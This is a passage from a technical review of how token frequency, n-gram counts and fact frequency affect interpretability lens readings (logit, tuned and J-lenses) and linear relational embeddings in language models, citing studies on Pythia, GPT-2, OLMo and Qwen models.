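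The 98% comes from an early point in training. At first the effect of frequency rises steeply, while the effect of 5-gram probability stays flat or dips slightly below zero. R² is highest when the frequency effect peaks, reaching between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. At that point the models' predictions depend mostly on which words are common. Then the 5-gram effect grows, the frequency effect shrinks and R² drops sharply, before all three stabilize. From training step 128 at the latest, R² stays at or above 0.5, even for the largest models.

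In fully trained models, the three quantities explain at least half of the variance, but well under 98%. The drop is greatest in the largest Pythia models, which rely less on frequency and more on 5-grams than the small ones do. The largest models also score higher on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the models' predictions reflect more complex cues as well. Models of every size still give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts imply, which is a reason to keep frequency as a separate predictor in a lens regression.

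Nguyen saw a similar order in his TinyStories model. During training, its predictions moved closer to rules that use one to four tokens of context and later away from them, but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. Both studies describe training checkpoints, not layers, so neither shows that the early layers of a finished model base their predictions on frequency.

We also can't infer much about top tokens from an R² of 0.5. Some words are thousands of times more common than others, and models give the common ones far more probability on average. A regression can explain much of this variation in probability and still fail to identify the model's top choice in a particular sentence.

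The choice of test words further limits the result. Every word was a single token for all the models, so the study doesn't cover the later pieces of long words, which counts predict especially well. The sentences had no capital letters after the first word, which excludes nearly all names, though names feature in many lens examples.

Michaelov and colleagues repeated the regressions using OpenWebText, a smaller web collection, to get counts for models trained on the Pile, and vice versa. The fit hardly changed, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use a substitute corpus. The result also means that a good fit doesn't prove the model learned its predictions from the passages counted, because the counts may only reflect general patterns of English.

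### Comparing whole distributions

Izzo compared the Pythia models' entire next-token distribution, rather than the top token or the actual next word, with counts from the Pile. He chose about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens from the training text. He binned the contexts by length and frequency and drew from each bin, because otherwise almost all of the sampled contexts would have been ones that occur only once.

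For 20% of these contexts, the counts and the model matched almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. The sample heavily over-represents frequent contexts, so this percentage doesn't apply to ordinary text. Agreement generally improved with model size, although the two largest models are harder to compare with the rest because their developers set their initial weights incorrectly.

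These are some of the best and worst matches for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Context | Occurrences | Distance between counts and model |
|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 0.00 |
| `-type="table-fn` | 5,380,615 | 0.01 |
| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 0.79 |
| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 1.00 |

The first two are pieces of markup with almost fixed continuations. The last phrase occurred only once, so the counts give a probability of 1 to the word that followed it, while the model makes a better prediction by spreading its probability over many plausible words. Most of the large mismatches are of this kind. In the worst-fitting tenth of the sample, the median context occurred only twice in the Pile.

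The result for the line of code is more surprising, because the line occurs 14,151 times and its counts should be reliable. But the next token starts a name that the programmer made up, so it could be almost anything. Izzo found that, in general, contexts with more varied continuations had much larger distances, even among those with at least 10,000 occurrences. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Sampling error can't explain a distance as large as 0.79, because estimating the probabilities of 1,000 equally likely tokens from 14,000 occurrences would produce a distance of only about 0.1.

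Among these frequent but unpredictable contexts, the model's output matched the counts better when the context was longer. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer express a wider range of distributions. Nguyen's simpler explanation is that short phrases rarely appear in the training data with nothing before them, so the model has had little training in predicting from the phrase alone. He trained a second transformer that could use only one token of context, and its predictions were much closer to the two-token counts than the ordinary model's were. Either way, a lens prompt of a few words may produce an output far from the counts even if the counts are large.

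Izzo also checked whether the mismatches could come from random variation between training runs. At the two largest model sizes in this check, separate runs differed less from each other than they did from the counts, so much of the mismatch is systematic.

The unembedding matrix might also have contributed to the mismatch between the models' outputs and the counts. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the matrix must produce a score for every token in the vocabulary from a final hidden state of only 2,560 numbers, which limits the distributions the model can express. But when Izzo fitted hidden states and a matrix of that size directly to the counts, they matched far better than any of the models did. However, this fit had to handle only the 84,000 test contexts, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training.

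Because Izzo used only contexts from the training text, his results don't show how closely a model follows backed-off counts on a new prompt.

### Counts and commonsense questions

The clearest null result comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two possible answers. In one example, Jill buys a new dress but wears an old hat because she thinks the ___ will be less noticeable, and the model has to choose between "dress" and "hat".

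Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, used infini-gram to find the longest piece of each sentence that occurs in a pretraining corpus. They plotted its length and its count against the margin by which a model preferred the correct answer. Neither plot showed a visible correlation across the benchmark's 1,267 validation sentences. They judged this by eye and didn't calculate a coefficient, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

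This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer matches made the ∞-gram more accurate, because they measured how well a match at the end of the prompt predicts the next token. In the WinoGrande test, the longest match can come from anywhere in the sentence, so it might be "so she only bought a new", which is the same whichever answer is right. A fairer test of n-gram counts would compare how often "the hat would be" and "the dress would be" occur. Even that might not work well, because WinoGrande was built using an algorithm to reduce the biases that a machine could exploit.

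The null result suggests that the amount of overlap between a prompt and the corpus is a poor guide to a model's preferences, and that match length can't replace a baseline that scores the candidate tokens themselves. It doesn't show that counts fail to predict answers. Gevers and colleagues also found complete copies of 22 of the sentences in RedPajama. LLaMA models weren't significantly more accurate on these than on the others, though 22 is a small number for such a test.

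### Which tokens the counts predict

Counts predict the next token best when the preceding text leaves little choice, as in the word endings and stock phrases that the ∞-gram completes well. Izzo's templates are similar, and there the counts agree with a model's output, not just with text. Counts probably also work well for function words in set phrases, like "in" after "born", but none of these studies reports a separate figure for them. Overall frequency helps to explain why a model gives function words high probability as a group, but not why it predicts "in" rather than "at" in a particular sentence.

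Counts do much worse on the first token of a name, on words in open-ended positions, and after wording that is rare in the corpus. Researchers tend to find lens readings interesting in these same cases. In the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, the counts might not even predict the model's final answer. If they don't, it is unremarkable that they also fail to predict the lens reading "spider" at a middle layer.

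An average over ordinary text would therefore be too high a reference value for most lens claims, because word endings and stock phrases raise it. It is better to calculate the agreement at the last layer on the same prompts, with the same baseline, and for the same kind of token as in the claim.

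## How token frequency shapes readings at earlier layers

At the last layer, every lens converges on the model's own prediction, so agreement with corpus counts depends only on the model. At earlier layers it also depends on the lens, since the same hidden state can give very common words under the tuned lens and rare fragments under the logit lens. Interpreting either result requires knowing which tokens each lens tends to return when the state contains little information.

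### Common words in early tuned-lens readings

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The models predicted the next token of passages from English Wikipedia, which the researchers had cut off at random word boundaries. Some prompts were only two words long, such as "Volume production", and others ran to several sentences. At each layer the researchers recorded the lens's top token and sorted it into one of four buckets by its frequency in Wikipedia:

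| Bucket | Share of all tokens in Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| 10 most frequent tokens | 23–25% |
| next 90 | 16–20% |
| next 900 | 16–21% |
| all other tokens | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only 33% at the final layer. The other three models showed a similar trend. By the final layer, different tokens had replaced almost 80% of the first-layer predictions from this top-ten group and nearly all of those from the rarest group. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers produce statistically safe tokens and later layers replace them as they incorporate more context.

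The frequencies come from Wikipedia, not from each model's training text. This should hardly affect the top bucket, since words like "the" and "of" are near the top in any large English collection, but it could move tokens between the lower buckets. Pythia's training text, the Pile, for instance, contains a lot of code, so brackets and line breaks are probably more common there than in Wikipedia. The Pile is public, so anyone could repeat the analysis for Pythia using counts from it.

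About 20% of the common first-layer tokens matched the final prediction. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always returned "the" would probably match well under 20% of the time. The first-layer state must therefore contain some useful information, most plausibly the identity of the latest word. In Nguyen's small Wikipedia model, the most common continuation of that one word matched the final output 26% of the time. The models and prompts differ, but the two figures are close enough to make a bigram table, which uses only the previous token, a sensible baseline for first-layer readings.

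### Rare tokens in early logit-lens readings

When Gupta and colleagues switched to the logit lens, the pattern reversed, and most top tokens at early layers came from the lowest-frequency bucket.

Their explanation is that the logit lens fails to decode early states and the rarest bucket contains most of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 98% are outside the thousand most frequent, so a lens that ranked tokens at random would put a rare token first 98% of the time. The logit lens gave fragments like "vah" and "valea" for the question about the colour of Mars, as one would expect from a random ranking.

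Belrose and colleagues had already measured the underlying problem in 2023. They averaged the probability that the logit lens gives each token over many positions, and did the same for the model's final predictions. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would be equal for every token. Their measure of bias is the KL divergence between them:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell)$$

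where $\bar p$ is the model's average final prediction and $\bar q_\ell$ is the average reading at layer $\ell$. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is typically too low by a factor of 16, if we weight tokens by how often the model predicts them. By comparison, the final predictions of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

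Belrose and colleagues do not say which tokens the logit lens underestimates, but Gupta and colleagues' plots for Pythia-6.9B show that it gives common tokens far too little probability in early layers. One likely reason is that the later layers' additions to the hidden state, which the logit lens leaves out, do not average to zero. If these additions normally raise the probability of common tokens, leaving them out lowers that probability in every early reading.

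A biased lens can also make the model's prediction appear to change gradually across layers. Suppose the logit lens gives commas too little probability at layer 10 on every prompt. Their probability will then rise between layer 10 and the output regardless of the prompt, so the rise is not evidence that the model has learned something from the context. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a person whose beliefs always shift in a predictable direction, which a rational person's beliefs should not do.

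### Why a tuned lens returns the average prediction

The tuned lens fixes this bias, but its training objective gives common tokens an advantage of another kind. Let $p$ be the model's final distribution for a random context, $q(h)$ the distribution that the lens returns for the hidden state $h$, and $\bar p = \mathbb{E}[p]$ the average of the final distributions. We can split the training loss into two parts:

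$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q(h))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p_v \log\frac{\bar p_v}{q_v(h)}\right]$$

The first part does not involve the lens, so training can only reduce the second. Now suppose that the hidden state is independent of the final prediction. We can then average $p_v$ separately from $q_v(h)$, and the second part becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v \bar p_v \log\frac{\bar p_v}{q_v(h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q(h))\right]$$

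A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible lens returns $\bar p$ for every state. The tuned lens can get close by setting its matrix $A_\ell$ to zero and using the constant $b_\ell$ to produce the average prediction. It may not match $\bar p$ exactly, because $b_\ell$ has only a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

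Real hidden states are rarely this empty. In general, the distribution that minimises the loss is

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}[p \mid h]$$

which is the average of the final predictions over all contexts that lead to the state $h$. If the state reveals only the latest word, the best lens returns the model's average prediction after that word. For a well-trained model, this should be close to the bigram probabilities in the corpus.

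Averaging predictions across contexts favours common tokens, even when the model rarely ranks them first. Suppose there are only three contexts, all equally frequent. The model always gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to "Paris" in the first context, "spider" in the second and "billion" in the third. The average prediction is 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the other words. A lens that cannot distinguish the contexts will rank "the" first every time, although the model never does. The rise from 33% to over 75% in Pythia's readings could arise the same way.

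The J-lens has no equivalent of $b_\ell$. Yan and colleagues show that if the hidden states are Gaussian, its matrix equals the linear part of the affine map that best predicts the readout by least squares. But the least-squares map also has a constant term, which the J-lens formula omits. That term makes the map return the average readout when the input is uninformative. Without it, the J-lens should turn an uninformative state into a weak and fairly arbitrary vector, which the final normalisation then scales up. This would fill the list with noise rather than common words. Yan and colleagues themselves attribute the J-lens's failure at early layers to the model's nonlinearity and to non-Gaussian hidden states.

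### Whether the guess is in the model or in the lens

Gupta and colleagues argue that the tuned lens itself does not produce the common tokens. They used a separate map for each layer, with the same loss for all of them. If KL training always favoured common tokens, they reason, these tokens would dominate at all layers, but they dominate only in the early ones.

This is a good reply to the claim that the tuned lens favours common tokens regardless of its input. But the derivation above predicts the same pattern, because the lens should fall back on the average only where the state contains little information about the next token, which is most likely in early layers.

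They also checked whether the tuned lens gives common tokens too much probability. Over many prompts, each token's average probability at early layers matched its average at the final layer. However, any lens that minimises the loss would pass this test, because it outputs $\mathbb{E}[p \mid h]$, whose average over all states is $\bar p$. The lens in the three-context example passes because it gives "the" an average probability of 0.4, as the model does, but it ranks "the" first in every context, while the model never does.

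In their most direct test, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on the loss, to make the lenses treat it like a token from the third bucket. They report that in Pythia-6.9B, "the" remained the second most common top token in early layers. They conclude that the early states really contain information about common tokens.

The conclusion depends on how they reduced the influence of "the", and their description allows two readings. One is that they shrank the term for "the" in the KL sum at every position. The distribution that minimises this altered loss gives "the" about a thousandth of its former odds, so the word should rarely have appeared at the top of the list. The fact that it stayed there would then be evidence of something the lens could not remove. That might be information in the hidden states, or it might be that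 the unembedding row for "the" is similar to the rows for "a", "of" and other common words, which the training still favoured. The lens learns one map for the whole hidden state, so it cannot easily lower "the" while raising those words.

Alternatively, they may have given less weight to positions where "the" was the next word. The model also gives "the" some probability at many other positions, so the average prediction would still give it substantial probability. A lens that only returned this average would then also pass the test.

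Under either interpretation, the experiment changed the treatment of only one word, and it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the lens or the model. Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens came entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. This suggests many early "guesses" come from the average hidden state, not the state for the particular prompt. An easy check would be to feed the tuned lens a layer's average hidden state. If it returns the same common tokens as it does for real prompts, the individual states have added nothing to the reading.

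The tuned lens tracks some things that the model uses. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues took a hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice exam question. After an early-layer swap, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a late-layer swap, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above everything else. The match was also good for GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B but failed for Llama3-8B, where the lens ranked "neutral" highly although it was not an option. These results support the lens's readings of answer options in the middle of the network. The swaps did not test whether an early state pushes the output towards "the", which a similar experiment for common words would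 have to show.

### Apparent depth and predictability

The fallback to common words also affects claims about how early a model reaches its answer. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this layer averaged about 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They infer that easy words need less computation.

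If a lens shows "the" at layer 5 on most prompts, its layer-5 reading will usually match the final prediction when that prediction is "the", even if the prompt has had no effect by then. Gupta and colleagues obtained similar results when they recorded the last time a token reached the top rank, which reduces the influence of a single chance match at an early layer. A stronger control would compare prompts where the model's final prediction is "the" with prompts where it is something else. If "the" is equally likely to rank first at early layers in both groups, its early appearance is not evidence that the model will predict it.

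Their results on factual answers show an effect of how predictable a token is from the preceding tokens, rather than of its overall frequency. They used questions with short answers, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and analysed only the cases that the model got right. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. A table of n-gram counts would also rank "City" highly after "New York". An early reading of "City" is therefore weak evidence that the model has retrieved a fact by that layer, while an early reading of "New" would be more informative.

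### The text used to fit the lens

The derivation averages over the text used to train the lens, which need not be the model's own training text. Belrose and colleagues used part of the model's pretraining validation set where they could get one, and the Pile's validation set for GPT-2 and BLOOM. Their settings of 250 steps and about 262,000 tokens per step imply roughly 66 million tokens for each lens. A tuned lens for GPT-2 therefore falls back on GPT-2's average predictions for text from the Pile. infini-gram offers a free index of the Pile's validation set, so researchers can count its tokens directly.

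The J-lens depends on its fitting text through the average derivative $J_\ell$. *Sparse Readout Prism* introduces the term "corpus conditionality" for how changing only the fitting text can change a lens's token rankings for the same hidden state. In the clearest case, the comparison of English and Chinese lenses for Ministral-3-8B described earlier, the two lenses disagreed on all 80 prompts at layer 22, the earliest layer tested. When the researchers refitted a lens on other texts in the same language, its top token at that layer changed on at most 10% of prompts.

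They found large differences on Qwen3.5-9B too. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses disagreed about the top token, with 100 fitting texts per lens:

| Lenses compared | Layer 21 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, English and Chinese text | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| J-lens, English and German text | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| ridge lens, English and Chinese text | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
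| J-lens and ridge lens, both with English text | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

A ridge lens, a relative of the tuned lens, uses regression to find its map. The last row shows that changing the method can matter as much as changing the language. Tripling the number of fitting texts made little difference to the J-lens comparisons, so the disagreement is not just noise from a small sample. But the researchers ran the same-language refits only on Ministral, so the Qwen figures have no direct estimate of that noise.

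Some of these disagreements are translations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To see how often this happens, the researchers broke the rows of the unembedding matrix into components that several tokens share, then found the component that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the token, this component was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. Many disagreements are therefore more than a choice between two words for the same thing.

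This undermines the use of lens readings to infer which language a model works in internally. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the J-lens readings of a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the model's intermediate processing is in English. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script in the readings was Latin with the lens fitted on English text and Chinese with the lens fitted on Chinese text. Such splits were rarer with 300 fitting texts, but the language of the listed words depends partly on the text the researcher chooses for fitting.

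A corpus comparison can go wrong for the same reason. If the lens lists the Chinese word for London, an index of English text will give it a count near zero, and corpus frequency will seem not to explain the reading. Matching the language of the lens to that of the index avoids the worst of these errors. Another option is to merge translations in both the lens readings and the corpus counts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words about falsehood, which included both languages because the J-lens for Qwen3-8B returned both.

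The researchers fitted that lens on just 24 texts of step-by-step reasoning, each cut to 128 tokens. Nobody knows how much the choice of fitting text matters within one language, because the same-language refits for Ministral all drew on the same general web collection. Reasoning text probably contains "wrong" and "mistake" more often than ordinary web pages do, so the lens might be biased towards those words. Because the researchers used the same lens for all the models they compared, a constant bias would largely cancel out, but it would matter more for a claim based on one reading. The same concern applies to tests of evaluation awareness, and *Sparse Readout Prism* proposes varying how often the fitting text discusses oversight while keeping its language and task fixed.

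The fitting text is therefore a second corpus to control for, but it is much easier to search than the pretraining corpus. Gurnee and colleagues' thousand sequences contain 128,000 tokens, and the 24 reasoning texts contain at most 3,072. A researcher can count every word in them within seconds. If "fictional" tops a reading and also occurs in the fitting text, the obvious test is to refit the lens without the passages that contain it.

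Fitting a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took about 11 hours on one A40 graphics card, so 1,000 texts would take about 110 hours. But $J_\ell$ is an average over texts, so anyone who saves partial averages for small groups of texts can leave out a group without rerunning the model.

### Scores that reward common words

Researchers often evaluate a lens by the rank it gives to the model's final prediction, where lower is better. This score is easy to misread because many predictions are common words. For Pythia-6.9B, a fixed list of the ten most frequent tokens would contain the final prediction 33% of the time, without using any hidden state. If the full vocabulary were ranked by frequency, the true next word in Wikipedia would have a median rank between 100 and 1,000, since the 100 most common tokens cover less than half of the text and the 1,000 most common cover more than half.

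In an amateur's attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, the J-lens gave the model's final prediction a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, over 60 prompts. Using 150 fitting sequences instead of 30 did not help. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so this result is less damaging than it seems. But in the GPT-2 test the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain because the J-lens includes effects on later words. However, both GPT-2 models are small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on them.

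The experimenter then checked how much of each lens's score came from token frequency. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector to every state, and the unembedding matrix turns this vector into a fixed score for each token. Both lenses include these fixed scores on every prompt and at every layer. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the fixed scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so frequency accounts for about 43% of their variance.

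The normalisation's added vector gives each token a fixed score, whatever the prompt. Removing these scores worsened the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, which means that much of its apparent success there had nothing to do with the prompt. The J-lens's rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the roughly 25,000 that a random order would give. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so frequency didn't explain the difference between the two. Llama and Qwen models use a normalisation without the added vector, so they don't have this source of frequency bias.

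Rank scores can be misleading. The experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the J-lens matrix's entries to zero, and the modified lens beat the logit lens on rank scores at 7 of the 11 layers. It did so by returning almost the same common tokens every time. Across the 60 prompts, it had only nine different top tokens, and its top-five lists contained only filler such as commas and spaces.

A study that reports ranks should also report the score of a fixed frequency list and the number of different top tokens across its prompts. Subtracting each token's average log-probability over many unrelated prompts from its log-probability in the reading helps by removing any bias the lens has on every prompt. Like PMI, the corrected values can overrate rare tokens, so they need the same minimum counts.

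### Frequency in the model's weights

Researchers also use the unembedding matrix to read a model's weights without any prompt. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a component made up of thousands of channels. When a channel is active, it adds its own fixed vector, called its writer, to the hidden state. Multiplying a writer by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the tokens it promotes.

*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* compares the frequency of these promoted tokens across groups of channels. The main group is the core, the 16 channels in each layer whose writers are most strongly aligned with, or opposed to, the direction that activates them. One control group has writers of the same length, and another is a random selection. The table gives the median frequency rank of the promoted tokens, where 1 is the most frequent token:

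| Model | Core | Same-length writers | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters | 9,249 | 11,033 | 11,286 |
| 124 million parameters, longer context | 7,843 | 10,708 | 9,972 |
| 124 million parameters, shorter context | 9,450 | 11,248 | 10,852 |
| 29 million parameters | 1,341 | 891 | 2,359 |

In the three larger models, the tokens the core promotes are somewhat more common than those the controls promote, but in the smallest model they are rarer than those of the same-length group. Even in the larger models, the shift is modest and most of the listed tokens are rare. Only 2 of the 1,152 core channels in the largest model met the researchers' strict definition of a channel that promotes common words.

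The gap in the largest model narrowed when the researchers removed the leading directions of the unembedding matrix, the few along which its rows vary most. This suggests that part of the information about a token's frequency is stored in a few directions that many tokens share. If so, a hidden state that lies along one of them will raise or lower the logits of a whole class of common words at once, regardless of the prompt's topic.

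The researchers also tested what these channels do when the model runs. In each layer of the largest model, they reversed the 16 writers that most strongly oppose the direction that activates them. Compared with reversing other writers of similar size and activity, this shifted the model's output towards common tokens by 0.52 in average log frequency. Reversing writers that reinforce their activating direction caused no clear shift. The opposed channels therefore seem to help keep the output from drifting towards common tokens, which would be hard to guess from their token lists.

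Those lists are a poor guide to most other channels as well. Only about one channel in twelve noticeably changed the scores of next-token candidates, and most of these were in the last quarter of the network. Most of the others acted mainly through later layers. A frequency pattern in weight-based lists is therefore weak evidence about hidden-state readings. Removing the leading directions carries over more easily, since a researcher can apply the same step to a lens. If "insomnia" stays near the top of a reading after this step, the shared frequency directions did not put it there.

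## Pretraining frequency and the strength of linear representations

The frequency of a single token can bias a lens, and the frequency of a whole fact may change the hidden state the lens decodes. Each of the three lenses applies the same linear or affine map to every state at a given layer before decoding it. A model may encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but a lens will show "Paris" only if such a map can extract it from the hidden state. Facts that appear often in the training text seem easier to extract this way. Most of the evidence comes from maps that researchers build for one relation at a time, such as country to capital.

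### One map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built these maps mainly for GPT-J. One of their examples is the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the name, partway through the network. Let $o$ be the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next word. The layers in between compute a complicated function, $o = F(s)$. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces this function with an affine map that all the subjects of one relation share:

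$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $r$ is the relation, in this case "plays the instrument". The matrix and the constant come from derivatives. Close to the state $s_i$ of some example subject, the function is approximately

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_i$. Hernandez and colleagues average this approximation over eight examples:

$$W_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

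Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven examples and their answers, which makes the model more likely to reply with an instrument. The Jacobian is known to underestimate how far $o$ moves when $s$ changes, because of normalisation inside the model. The researchers correct for this with a $\beta$ greater than 1, which makes the map steeper.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) combined the constant from the LRE for capitals with the matrix from the LRE for largest cities. They tested this hybrid in Olmo 3 7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the unmodified LRE for capitals, while the constant alone gave none. So the constant mostly selects the relation, and the matrix supplies the information about the particular country.

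The J-lens matrix is also an average of Jacobians, but it comes from general text and has no added constant, so a J-lens cannot pick out the capital specifically and can only show whatever is most prominent in the state. The constant matters less for some relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, a matrix alone does nearly as well as a full LRE on morphology (how words change form).

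### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. The LRE's token is the highest-scoring entry of

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(\text{LRE}(s))$$

which makes the LRE a vocabulary readout with a relation-specific map in front. If the map is the identity and the constant is zero, it becomes the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues used the logit lens as one of their baselines, and the LRE agreed with the model much more often. They also turned the LRE into a tool called the attribute lens, which shows the likely objects of one chosen relation at every layer. It can show an attribute that never reaches the model's output.

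Faithfulness measures whether the LRE agrees with the model, so an LRE that repeats the model's mistake still counts as faithful. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only facts that the model got right. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean the share of correct object tokens, so figures from different papers may not be comparable when the model makes errors.

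The second score, causality, tests whether editing the subject's state changes the answer. Suppose the model predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and the aim is to make it predict "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens. Let $o'$ be the final state for Cat Stevens. With $\beta = 1$, running the LRE backwards gives the necessary edit to the state for Miles Davis:

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, the researchers use an approximate inverse that keeps only the matrix's strongest directions, because the weak ones would overwhelm the edit with noise. They add $\Delta s$ to the hidden state and run the rest of the model. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

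Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested. It was low for others, such as companies and their chief executives, even though the test counted only facts that GPT-J answered correctly. The model evidently stores or retrieves some facts in ways that a single affine map cannot reproduce.

### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo and colleagues asked whether corpus frequency explains which relations have a good LRE. They used 25 factual relations from the same dataset and fitted LREs in GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, including eight checkpoints from OLMo training. The counts came from Batch Search for OLMo and from WIMBD for GPT-J.

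They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be misleadingly high. An early checkpoint may predict the same token for nearly every subject, and an LRE that always returns this token would then score well on faithfulness. For a similar reason, they dropped the landmark-to-continent relation, where 74% of the answers are Antarctica.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together. The correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone and of the objects alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Merullo and colleagues then looked for the average co-occurrence count above which mean causality exceeded 0.9, which they regard as nearly perfect linearity:

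| Model | Average subject-object co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one. Merullo and colleagues suggest model size may be the reason but note that three models are too few to tell.

These thresholds held at every stage of training. If the subject-object pairs of a relation average 2,000 co-occurrences by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, OLMo-7B very probably already has a good LRE for it. Pairs in another relation might reach that average only at the end of training, after 2 trillion tokens. At a steady rate, they would have averaged about 41 co-occurrences by the first checkpoint, so the LRE for that relation should form much later, a difference that training time alone would not produce.

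A threshold of this kind applies to a relation's average count, not to each of its facts. A relation can average 2,000 with a few very common pairs and many rare ones, so finding 2,500 matches for a single pair in infini-gram does not guarantee that a lens will show the object.

### Accurate answers without a linear map

Relations that a model answers well usually have high causality too. In the final model, causality and accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt differed by 11% on average. The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception, because OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in Dolma. OLMo-7B had learned most of the facts from those few mentions, but not in a form that one LRE could capture.

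Causality can also exceed accuracy during training. At one point, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of 42%. Gaps like this closed as training went on.

These results cover only factual relations. Merullo and colleagues left other kinds of relations for future work because accurate counts are much easier to get for facts. For example, language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to the word "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris".

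Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, since testing one properly would mean pretraining models again on altered text.

### Estimating corpus counts from a model

If frequent facts have better LREs, a good LRE should indicate a frequent fact. That would help researchers study models whose weights are public but whose training text is not. Merullo and colleagues therefore reversed the analysis and predicted corpus counts from a model's behaviour.

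Merullo and colleagues predicted pretraining counts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here, 100). One version used only the log-probability of the correct answer and the language model's average accuracy on the prompt. The other also used LRE scores, including faithfulness and causality. The researchers always tested the forest on a relation it had not seen in training, and treated a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

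On OLMo-7B, the version with LRE scores got the object's frequency right about 70% of the time. Its average error in natural logarithms was 2.1, or a factor of about 8. Without LRE scores, the error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67. The most useful feature was a strict form of causality that counts an edit as successful only if the target answer becomes the top prediction. Scrambling this feature changed accuracy by about 15%, compared with 5% for the faithfulness measures.

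The harder test was to fit the forest on one model and use it on another, as one would with a closed corpus. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten:

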